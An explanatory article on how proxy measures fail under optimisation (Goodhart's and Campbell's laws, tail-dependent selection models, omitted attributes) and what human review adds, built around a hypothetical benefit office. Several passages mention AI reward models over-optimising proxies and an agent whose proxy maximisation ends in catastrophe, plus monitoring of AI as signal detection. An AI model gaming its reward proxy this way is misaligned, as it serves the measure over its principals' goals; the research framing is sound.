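# How proxy measures fail in automated decision systems, and what human review changes

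## Proxies, goals and degrees of human review

An automated decision system is a computer program whose output determines, or helps determine, how an institution treats a person, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, a patient gets extra care or a borrower gets a loan. Because the program cannot work on the institution's purpose directly, it uses a proxy, which is something a computer can store and compare, such as a data match, a predicted cost or a test score. The institution trusts the proxy to track its purpose. Researchers study what happens when it doesn't, and whether having a person check the output limits the harm.

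This section uses a hypothetical case to introduce most of its terms. A benefit office pays an allowance to 100,000 people on condition that they live in the country. The office can't observe where they all live, so it obtains airline records, and a program stops payment to anyone who flew abroad and has no return flight on record after eight weeks. One recipient flies abroad for her father's funeral, returns by ferry, and finds that her allowance has stopped.

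The office's *goal*, what it wants from the decision, is to pay only people who are entitled. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the program uses in place of the goal, here the missing return flight. A *discrepancy* is the difference between the proxy's value and the goal's value for one person. For example, the proxy counts the ferry passenger as departed although she is still resident. Her case is also a *wrong flag*, a case that the system marks for adverse action although the person is entitled or innocent. A discrepancy can also favor someone who is not entitled. An emigrant who flies home for a weekend clears his record, drives back over the border and keeps his allowance. *Proxy failure* occurs when decisions do well on the proxy and badly on the goal. The office may stop every payment that meets its rule, on time, and still cut off people who are entitled.

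A proxy can be useful despite a few discrepancies, and often nothing better is available. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) treat every metric as a proxy for something else (clicks for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, arrests for crime), but they do not propose abandoning metrics. They worry about optimising them. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. It does this by reducing a numerical measure of error, so the measure is the target from the start. A proxy can also fail without machine learning, as the benefit office's rule does.

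### Where the idea came from

Writers on this subject usually cite Goodhart's law, often in words that Charles Goodhart did not write. Goodhart, a British economist, described the law's origin in an encyclopedia entry that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to base policy on the quantity of money. Each country chose, from several measures of money, the one that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and incomes had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

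Goodhart meant the remark as a half-joke and based it on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique, a related argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes. The oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened some of the relationships anyway. Goodhart later explained that the people under control adjust their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authority, which wants to claim success, may adjust its own conduct or overlook manipulation. For example, a benefit office that reports "payments stopped" to its minister has little reason to look for ferry passengers.

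Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader claim in the same decade. Campbell's law is that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers under pressure can inflate the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded. A burglar can also get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, so the use of the rate can distort sentencing as well as the statistics. Campbell took this evidence seriously but acknowledged that most of it was anecdotal.

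A proxy can be wrong from the start, without any decay over time. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, gives the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. Kerr identifies four causes: fascination with an "objective" criterion, too much weight on the parts of a job that are easy to see, hypocrisy, and a concern for morality or equity that overrides efficiency. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, had already replied to the original article that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a scheme that looks foolish may make sense. Anyone who claims that a proxy has failed therefore has to say which goal it fails. A benefit office, for example, also wants to pay quickly and spend little on checks.

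The version most people quote came two decades later, in Strathern's (1997) *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological comment on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996), whom Strathern cites, had said nearly the same thing a year earlier in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*. Both versions omit the statistical regularity and Goodhart's "tend". This makes them easier to apply but too strong, since read literally they would rule out any useful target.

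The ferry passenger fits Kerr's account best. She had never heard of the rule, so she was not reacting to it, and the proxy was wrong about her from the day the office adopted it. If word spreads and emigrants start to buy cheap return flights, Goodhart's and Campbell's accounts will also apply, and the rule, already crude, will become less informative. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail: a difference between proxy and goal, relationships that break at extreme values, mistaken causation, and gaming.

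### How far a person stands from the decision

How much harm a bad proxy does depends partly on who can intervene before a decision, such as stopping someone's payments, takes effect. Grading systems by their degree of human control goes back to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels range from a human doing everything to the computer acting without human involvement. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that one system can operate at different levels for different functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

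Decisions about benefits, loans or care need fewer steps. The *degree of review* is how much a person checks the system's output before it takes effect.

| Degree of review | In the benefit office | If no member of staff acts |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, with the score as advice | An officer examines the whole file and treats the missing flight as one piece of evidence | Payment continues |
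| A person approves each case | The program proposes a stop; an officer confirms or rejects it | Payment continues |
| A person checks exceptions or samples | The program stops payments; an officer looks at odd cases, or at one case in fifty | Payment stops |
| Review on appeal only | The program stops payments; an officer looks when a recipient objects | Payment stops |
| None | The program stops payments, and nobody will reopen the case | Payment stops |

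The right-hand column shows the biggest difference. A backlog delays stopping payments where an officer must decide or approve, but in every row below that it leaves people without money while they wait. When review happens only on appeal, recipients must also notice the error themselves, and they may not know that airline records were involved.

Exceptions and samples share a row because a person sees only some of the cases in both, but the office learns different things from each. If the program selects the exceptions (two passports under one name, say), staff never see cases that look ordinary, such as the ferry passenger's. Reviewing a random sample corrects few individual cases, but it lets the office estimate how many errors there are. Many real arrangements combine degrees of review, with approval first and an appeal afterwards.

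An *override* is a person's replacement of the system's output with another decision. Whether people override the system when they should depends on the type of review, which the table leaves out. *Substantive review* is review by a person who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. *Nominal review* exists on paper, but hardly anyone examines the case. Suppose one officer must approve 400 stops in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each without a pause. More time would not help much if the screen shows only a name and a missing flight, because the ferry ticket is *soft information*, which a person can learn, for instance by telephone, but which is not in the system's data. An officer who learns of the ticket may still need a manager's signature to act. Even an officer with the time, the ticket and the authority may keep the program's decision because of *automation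 bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

The override rate alone does not show which kind of review an office has. An officer who confirms 99 stops in 100 may be confirming them without checking, or the program may be right 99 times in 100. To find out which, someone has to investigate a batch of the same cases from scratch, without seeing the program's output, and compare the results.

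### Coding faults and harmful goals

Some bad automated decisions come from coding errors rather than from the choice of proxy. Suppose the program reads a return date of 3 April as 4 March, finds that this falls before the outward flight, and discards the entry. The airline records contain the return flight, but the program has failed to compute the proxy correctly. A programmer can fix this error, which would restore that traveller's allowance but would not help the woman on the ferry.

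Or suppose that a minister has told the office to cut the rolls by a tenth, regardless of who is entitled. Wrong flags then help meet that target, and a more accurate proxy would be unwelcome. This is an example of Kerr's third cause, hypocrisy, in which the rewarder gets the behaviour he wanted while claiming to want something else.

A wrong decision to stop a payment can come from the code, the proxy or the goal. If correct code would have prevented it, the code is at fault. If correct code would not have prevented it but knowing where the person really lives would have, the proxy failed. If the office would have stopped the payment even with that knowledge, the goal needs correcting, and neither better data nor a careful reviewer who follows instructions will fix the problem.

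Real cases mix flawed proxies with goals that reward their errors. An office with a savings target has little incentive to hunt for bugs, and a crude proxy may survive for years because its errors save money. Outsiders see the outcomes and have to infer the intention. Kerr reports that in Broward County, Florida, a court-appointed psychiatrist earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the same person competent. Of 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacitation. The fee schedule is hard to defend, but the count doesn't show whether the fees affected the verdicts, since most of the people who came before the court may well have been incapacitated. It also doesn't show whether anyone in the county wanted that result.

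### Error rates and overturn rates

Suppose an auditor could learn where all 100,000 recipients live. Over a year the program flags 1,000 people, of whom 700 have moved abroad and 300 have not. Among the 99,000 it doesn't flag, another 500 have moved abroad. The program has made 800 wrong decisions out of 100,000, an error rate of 0.8%. Wrong flags make up 30% of all flags but affect 0.3% of the 98,800 people who are entitled. Of the 1,200 who moved abroad, the program missed 500, or about 42%. All of these figures are error rates, so the office can truthfully announce that its program is 99.2% accurate even though it is wrong about three in ten of the people it cuts off.

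A single total of errors also counts a lost allowance and an overpayment equally, though the people making the decisions seldom see them as equally bad. Kerr gives the example of doctors, who risk guilt and a malpractice suit if they miss an illness but risk little, and may gain income, if they treat a healthy patient. They therefore accept many unnecessary treatments to avoid missing a few illnesses.

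No such auditor exists, and the nearest substitute is a full investigation of a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. Even that needs a benchmark, which may itself be a proxy. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records in which a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy appeared to predict a stroke. The records contained only strokes that someone had diagnosed and billed for, and the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Testing it against the same billing codes would have repeated the mistake. Thomas and Uminsky also cite waiting times in English emergency departments. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported this. Patients misremember, so the survey is also imperfect, but a 21-point gap is large enough to change whether the result counts as a success or a failure.

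Because full investigations cost money, the figure most readily available is often the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It measures errors only among the decisions people appeal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flagged people appeal, of whom 80 still live in the country and 20 have emigrated. A panel judges every appeal correctly and reverses 80 decisions. The overturn rate is 80%, while the share of all flags that are wrong is still 30%. Suppose the office then introduces a longer appeal form that many recipients cannot follow, and only 10 wrongly flagged people and 40 emigrants appeal. The overturn rate falls to 20%. The office could present this fall as an improvement, although the program has not changed and the same 300 people have lost money that the office owes them.

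Let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong, *a* the proportion of wrongly flagged people who appeal, and *b* the proportion of rightly flagged people who appeal. With a panel that makes no mistakes,

$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{w\,a}{w\,a + (1-w)\,b}$$

This equals *w* only when *a* and *b* are equal, meaning that people with a good case and people with a bad one are equally likely to appeal. There is rarely reason to expect that. Real panels also make mistakes, which widens or, by luck, narrows the gap between the two figures.

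Appeals also miss errors in the recipient's favour. Kerr describes an insurance company that measured the accuracy of its surgical payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients who received too little protested, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, and new staff soon learned the norm "When in doubt, pay it out!" In the benefit office, the 500 emigrants who still collect an allowance will not appeal.

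If the panel was right to reverse 80 decisions on appeal, at least 80 of the 1,000 flags, or 8%, were wrong. The true share depends on how many of the 900 people who did not appeal were also wrongly flagged, and the office can find out only by investigating some of them.

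## Mathematical accounts of why optimised proxies drift from goals

Most of the theory starts from one equation. Let G be the value of the goal in a particular case, M the value of the proxy, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The equation only restates the definition of a discrepancy, so it always holds. The results depend on how G and ξ vary across cases, whether they vary together, and how strictly the decision-maker selects on M.

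Suppose an employer tests the applicants for a job and hires whoever scores highest. G is how well an applicant would do the work, M is the test score, and zero on both scales stands for the average applicant. Assume that G and ξ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any high score then comes from ability and half from the discrepancy:

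$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,M = \frac{M}{2}$$

If ten people apply, the top score averages about 2.18, and the person who earned it performs at about 1.09. If 1,000 apply, the figures are about 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and performance roughly doubles, so an employer who took scores at face value would be more disappointed by the winner of the larger contest, even though that person would be a better employee. With normal distributions like these, stricter selection widens the gap between proxy and goal, but performance still improves. Doubling that improvement takes about a hundred times as many applicants.

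Decision theorists call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard correction, which is to pull each score towards the average. For the employer, this means halving every score. Her expectations become accurate, but the ranking doesn't change, so she hires the same person. Correcting the scores improves her choice only when the errors follow a recognisable pattern. In the paper's example, the true value varies by about 1, and the measurement is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal odds. A reading of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, since the alternative, 19, is far too unlikely. A reading of −8 means 2 by the same reasoning, so the candidate with the lower reading is the better one. The employer can make this correction only if she knows how the errors behave.

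### When large discrepancies are common

Very large discrepancies are almost impossible under a normal distribution. About one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion lies more than six above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chances shrink much more slowly. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the threshold always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number. Personal wealth, unlike height, roughly follows this pattern.

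El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the goal responds to increasingly strict selection under several such distributions, at first assuming that the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent. In one case, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's. As selection tightens, the expected goal among those selected rises and then levels off, at about 0.90 if the discrepancy averages 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation neither improves nor harms the goal.

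With a power-law discrepancy the goal falls. Suppose the density of ξ is proportional to x to the power −3.5, the rate of decay they use in their plots, and that the smallest discrepancy is 0.1. The model then gives these values:

| Minimum score for selection | Share of candidates selected | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 9 | 0.90 |
| 1.33 | 1 in 100 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 in 730 | 0.64 |
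| 10 | 1 in 88,000 | 0.52 |

Past the top tenth or so, each further tightening makes the result worse, until selection is hardly better than drawing lots. To see why, take the cut-off of 2. A candidate whose true value is 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 1 to pass, and a candidate whose true value is 0 needs at least 2. Power-law discrepancies that exceed a threshold tend to overshoot it in proportion to its size. Candidates of true value *g* who pass a cut-off of *m*, when the density decays at rate β, therefore have an average score of

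$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

which comes to 2.67 for the better candidate and 3.33 for the worse one. Above the cut-off, a higher score is now a bad sign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation among the top values of M a strong Goodhart effect.

M and G in this example have a correlation of 0.89 across the whole population, so the proxy would look reliable if an office checked it on ordinary cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller share than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is high enough to select the top 14% but no smaller share, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the table's example, following it would mean stopping at about the top half, although the goal keeps improving until about the top tenth.

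The effect of selecting on a proxy depends on how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, as research projects may be, a very high score may well mean that the office has found one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1. When the discrepancy's tail is heavier, the damage may still appear only under extreme selection, which in one of their plots means about one in four million. They could not solve the case of a log-normal discrepancy. Their computations suggest that the goal then rises, falls and rises again as selection tightens, but they caution that the numerical results may be unreliable.

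### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence means that the proxy's errors have the same distribution for good cases and bad ones, which is often implausible. For example, a lender who ranks applicants by their stated income should expect the largest exaggerations from people who could not otherwise get the loan.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions, let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, which is negative when larger discrepancies go with lower values of the goal. When selection keeps only scores above a very high threshold *m*,

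$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

They assume that *a* is larger than *b*, which keeps the fraction positive, so the goal still rises without limit even though the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this combination benign. If *b* is larger than *a* and *c* is sufficiently negative, the fraction is negative and the goal falls as M rises. But a careful designer would have noticed that M was negatively correlated with G from the start.

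Heavy tails are worse when the discrepancy also depends on the goal, because a proxy can then look sound and still select the worst cases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, the goal is never below zero, most cases lie near zero, and cases with lower goal values tend to have larger discrepancies. Very high scores then come almost entirely from cases with a goal close to zero, so the expected goal among selected cases sinks towards zero. A lighter tail speeds up this fall, contrary to what one would expect from the independent models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a more extreme case. At every value of the goal, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance, so standard checks for bias and spread would find nothing wrong. But its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens.

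The two papers use "strong" differently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang it means a negative correlation among top scorers, and for Majka and El-Mhamdi it means that the goal falls to its minimum. The example in the table is strong by the first definition but only weak by the second, because the goal falls back only to its average.

Dependence of this kind can arise when a system changes the people it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards what the program has already shown. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest true satisfaction scored 56,539, while the setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of 986. They warn against treating such a simple simulation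 as compelling evidence about real platforms.

### Four mechanisms

An equation with a single term for the gap between proxy and goal does not show what causes the gap. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together but need different fixes.

The employer's disappointment is an example of *regressional* failure, in which selecting for a high M also selects for a high ξ. A fraud unit that investigates the hundred claims with the highest risk scores will find less fraud than the scores predicted, even if the scores are unbiased across all claims. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure.

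*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches values at which the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a lender's past customers had between one and five credit cards, and those with more cards repaid more reliably. A model that extends this trend will give its best score to an applicant with 25 cards. If that score is wrong, either the designers fitted too simple a curve to a narrow range of data, or the relationship itself changes beyond that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can withstand.

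*Causal* failure requires someone to act on the proxy, whereas regressional and extremal failure need only selection. Suppose jobseekers who attend every appointment at an employment office find work sooner, because good health helps with both. The office sends reminders and fines absentees. Attendance rises, but health and employment do not change. The old attendance figures were accurate and useful for predicting who would find work, but attendance did not cause people to find it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured over-optimisation in trained AI models, gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that grades answers may come to give longer answers higher grades, and selecting on those grades then yields longer answers that are no better.

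*Adversarial* failure needs someone else with aims of their own, such as an emigrant who buys a cheap return flight to keep a benefit.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional failure first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a loose generalisation, and it fits a computer searching through possible plans better than a public office, where claimants can start gaming a crude rule the day they hear of it, before anyone has optimised anything. They also warn that dealing with one mechanism gives no protection against the others, which is true in both settings. For example, an employer who halves every test score is still exposed to applicants who cheat.

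### What the proxy leaves out

Designers often know what a proxy leaves out. A benefit office that counts stopped payments also cares about speed, courtesy and whether people can pay their rent, but measures only some of these. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, examine what happens to the unmeasured goals when all the goals draw on the same limited resources.

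In the model, the designer values several attributes, but the proxy rewards only some of them. A constraint limits the total, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go. The optimiser improves the proxy step by step until no improvement remains. The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. This is because, if an omitted attribute were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy rewards.

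One of their illustrations is a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention, and no attribute can fall below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. These two start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, so the proxy starts at 6 and total value at 18. The optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair alike. As it raises the proxy, total value also rises at first, so the proxy appears to work. Total value peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then only 10, so the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, while total value has fallen to 14.1, below its starting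 point.

The omitted attributes may have tolerable floors, so minimising them is not necessarily disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which it is. The main condition, compactness, means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to ensure this. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute has a low enough floor, then completely optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings total value below any chosen level, however clever the optimiser is.

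In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper forthcoming in 2026, Neth objects to compactness on two grounds. It is too weak, because floors may stop the damage early. In Neth's example, someone who values happiness and beauty equally starts with 2 units of each and maximises happiness alone. She ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, slightly more than her starting total of 4. Had she started with 3 of each, her total would have fallen. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value on which things can get only so bad, and proxies can plainly fail in those cases too.

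Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance, which requires that at least one omitted attribute is currently above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If this condition holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies that optimising the proxy must end in a state worse than the starting point. The platform example meets the condition. A benefit office that currently answers its telephone would also meet it if no number of correctly stopped payments could make up for never answering. This version is easier to apply because an official can ask of each omitted attribute whether losing it completely would outweigh any possible gain on the proxy. Like the original, it concerns only where optimisation ends up, not how long the decline takes.

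The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* may not apply directly to most institutions, because few optimise anything completely. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also raised concerns about how far its results apply to current real-world settings, although the meta-review was favourable overall (NeurIPS, 2020).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can prevent the loss. If the optimiser must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitably designed proxy is also a gain on the true goal. Alternatively, the designer can keep replacing the proxy to reward whichever attributes currently matter most, moving slowly enough to switch proxies in time. Neth replies that both remedies require information that the designer used a proxy for lack of. An office that always knew how much each attribute mattered could pursue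 the goal directly.

### The same problem with human workers

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI systems and treats as foundational their result that people shift effort towards the measurable tasks.

An office may be able to count the files a caseworker closes but not the useful calls they make to claimants. If it pays a bonus for each closed file, the effect on calls depends on how the two tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises the distinction in such models: tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Calls take time away from files, so the bonus discourages them.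 But learning the regulations makes it easier both to close files and to advise claimants, so a bonus for either task may encourage it.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when tasks are substitutes and an important one cannot be measured, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus. Their argument assumes that the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and is fairly indifferent about which tasks to spend it on. Human staff often meet these conditions, but an optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not, because nothing outside the proxy affects its choices and weakening the reward would not change what it pursues. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, develops the comparison between contracts that cannot cover every contingency and objectives that omit part of what a designer wants.

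### People who know what the system scores

The employee in Holmström and Milgrom's model responds to a measure of her own work. Applicants, claimants and pupils can also respond to the measures used to assess them, and they can often raise the measure M without changing the goal G.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example begin to buy coaching that raises their test scores but teaches them nothing useful for the job. The ranking would stay the same if coaching added the same number of points to everyone's score, but some applicants can afford more coaching than others. If the points gained have a variance of 2 and are independent of ability and of the original discrepancy, the variance of M rises from 2 to 4. Each point above the average score then predicts a quarter of a point of performance, down from half a point. The winner's score, measured from the new average, rises from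 4.58 to about 6.48, while expected performance falls from 2.29 to about 1.62.

The result is worse if weak applicants buy more coaching than strong ones. If the total variance of the discrepancy stays at 3 and its covariance with ability is −1, *a* + *c* is zero in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, and the score carries no information about performance.

Some responses to a proxy also serve the goal. An applicant who prepares by practising the actual work improves both their score and their ability to do the job. Distinguishing this from gaming requires knowing whether the action that raises the score also causes an improvement in what the score stands for, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

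Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In one, people know a selection is coming and exploit it for purposes they already had, as the coached applicants do. In the other, the authority creates the motive by offering a reward. They call the second a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and residents began to breed them. Withdrawing the reward can stop the breeding, but an employer cannot withdraw the job to stop the coaching.

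Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe essay-grading software, then used in at least 22 American states, that scores mainly sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. It gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. It also gave students from mainland China higher marks than expert graders did. One conjecture is that these students had memorised passages in advance.

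They also draw on research into English hospital targets in the 2000s, which identified three patterns also seen in Soviet factories. Managers avoid beating a target by much because they fear being set a higher one next year. Results cluster just inside the threshold. Staff also meet the target at the expense of work that nobody measures. Some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff into emergency departments, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in corridors and counted them as beds.

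Gaming can harm people who take no part in it. When some American teachers altered their pupils' test answers, those pupils began the following year with inflated scores. An honest teacher who then taught them could appear to have made them worse, and might lose her job. An institution can slow gaming by keeping its rule secret, but then people who are wrongly flagged, such as the ferry passenger, cannot see what they need to contest.

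### How hard to push

None of these results implies that an institution should give up its proxy. Even in the heavy-tailed example, choosing the top 1% gives an expected goal of 0.76, well above the 0.50 from choosing at random. The mistake is to keep tightening selection beyond the top 10%. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents, which it calls Goldilocks' law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. Yet for any positive amount of information, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's capability is limited enough.

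Demski and Garrabrant describe one way to build in such a limit, called quantilization. The designer starts with a range of actions whose average error is known to be at most some small value *c*, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. The expected overestimate is then at most *c*/*f*. If *c* is 0.1, the bound is 1 when choosing from the top tenth and 10 when choosing from the top hundredth. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller. The weakness is that someone has to supply *c* and a trustworthy starting range. Demski and Garrabrant also note that reducing *f* will seem to improve results until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

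Many administrative systems never come near the extremes that the theorems on tails depend on. The benefit office's rule has only two outcomes, a return flight on record or none, so it has no top scores that a heavy tail could distort. A program that searches millions of possible outputs for the highest score is much more exposed. For systems in between, such as risk scores that rank a whole population, the exposure depends on the shape of the discrepancy's tail, which none of these papers measures in a working system. Majka and El-Mhamdi list this measurement as future work.

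Without it, Neth's fallback is to optimise until things start getting worse and then stop. This requires much less knowledge than the other remedies, but someone, perhaps a human reviewer, must be able to see that progress towards the goal is reversing while the proxy is still rising.

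## Models of what a human reviewer adds and takes away

The simplest model treats review as a second filter behind the program. A share π of the program's flags is correct. A reviewer removes a share *c* of the wrong flags and, by mistake, a share *b* of the correct ones. Precision, the share of the remaining flags that are correct, is then

$$\frac{\pi(1-b)}{\pi(1-b)+(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

Suppose the benefit office's program flags 10,000 people, of whom 60% have emigrated. The officers catch half of the wrong flags (*c* = 0.5) and mistakenly clear one emigrant in twenty (*b* = 0.05). The office then cuts off 5,700 of the 6,000 emigrants and 2,000 of the 4,000 people who are still entitled, so precision rises from 60% to 74%.

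Review raises precision whenever *c* is larger than *b*. The two are equal for an officer who clears cases at random, so the mix of right and wrong flags stays the same however many she clears. Measuring *c* and *b* is difficult because someone has to know which flags are wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 51% of the planted false positives and 10% of the correct ratings. If the benefit office's officers disagreed with flags at those rates and cleared every flag they disagreed with, its precision would be 73%.

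An officer cannot set *c* and *b* independently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong and may lack the access, attention or training to find them. The textbook version assumes that the strength of the cues follows bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong flags. Under that assumption, if an officer with the values above became suspicious enough of flags to catch 80% of the wrong ones, she would also clear 21% of the emigrants. To catch more wrong flags and clear fewer emigrants, she needs better cues, such as a ferry ticket.

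The filter also cannot find people whom the program failed to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates correcting payment errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, assuming that 80% of the AI's flags are real errors. If reviewers work only from the flags and fix every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions reach the error target, compared with 24 if reviewers fix only 60% of those errors but also carry out ordinary reviews.

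### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Suppose the office connects its program to more databases and it flags 100,000 people, with 60% of the flags still correct. The same officers have time to review only 10,000 cases, and they leave 2,000 wrong flags among them. The other 90,000 flags take effect without review, and 36,000 of those are wrong. The number of flags has grown tenfold, while wrong actions have grown nineteenfold, from 2,000 to 38,000.

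In general, if volume grows *k*-fold and the number of reviewed cases stays fixed, wrong actions grow by a factor of

$$\frac{k-c}{1-c}$$

With *k* = 10, this value is 11 for reviewers who catch a tenth of wrong flags and 91 for those who catch nine-tenths. An office with careful reviewers therefore stands to lose the most when it has more flags than they can check.

A more accurate program can compensate, but only if it improves a great deal. To keep wrong actions at 2,000, the office would need about 98% of its 100,000 flags to be correct. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives a similar example: if applications to a review agency triple and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. It adds that better programs may make reviewers worse, since inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.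 It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If so, *c* falls as π rises, and the fixed values in the example overstate how effective reviewers are.

The officers could instead give all 100,000 cases a tenth of the usual time. This removes more wrong flags if they catch more than a tenth as many in a short look as in a full one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked drafts against company accounts by looking up one line at a time. The model caught about a third of the planted errors with one lookup per draft and all of them with nine, so it would find almost three times as many errors by using one lookup on each of nine drafts as by using all nine on one draft. The result does not transfer directly to people, and it depends on the error being visible in the record, which the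 ferry ticket was not.

Choosing the right cases to review may help more. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that a conference should assign any extra reviews to papers near the line between acceptance and rejection, where another opinion is most likely to change the outcome. If the benefit office could select 10,000 flags of which only 20% were correct, its officers would remove 4,000 wrong flags instead of 2,000. But the program would have to identify which of its own flags are doubtful, and it can't distinguish the ferry passenger from an emigrant.

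### Other ways that automation can magnify a failure

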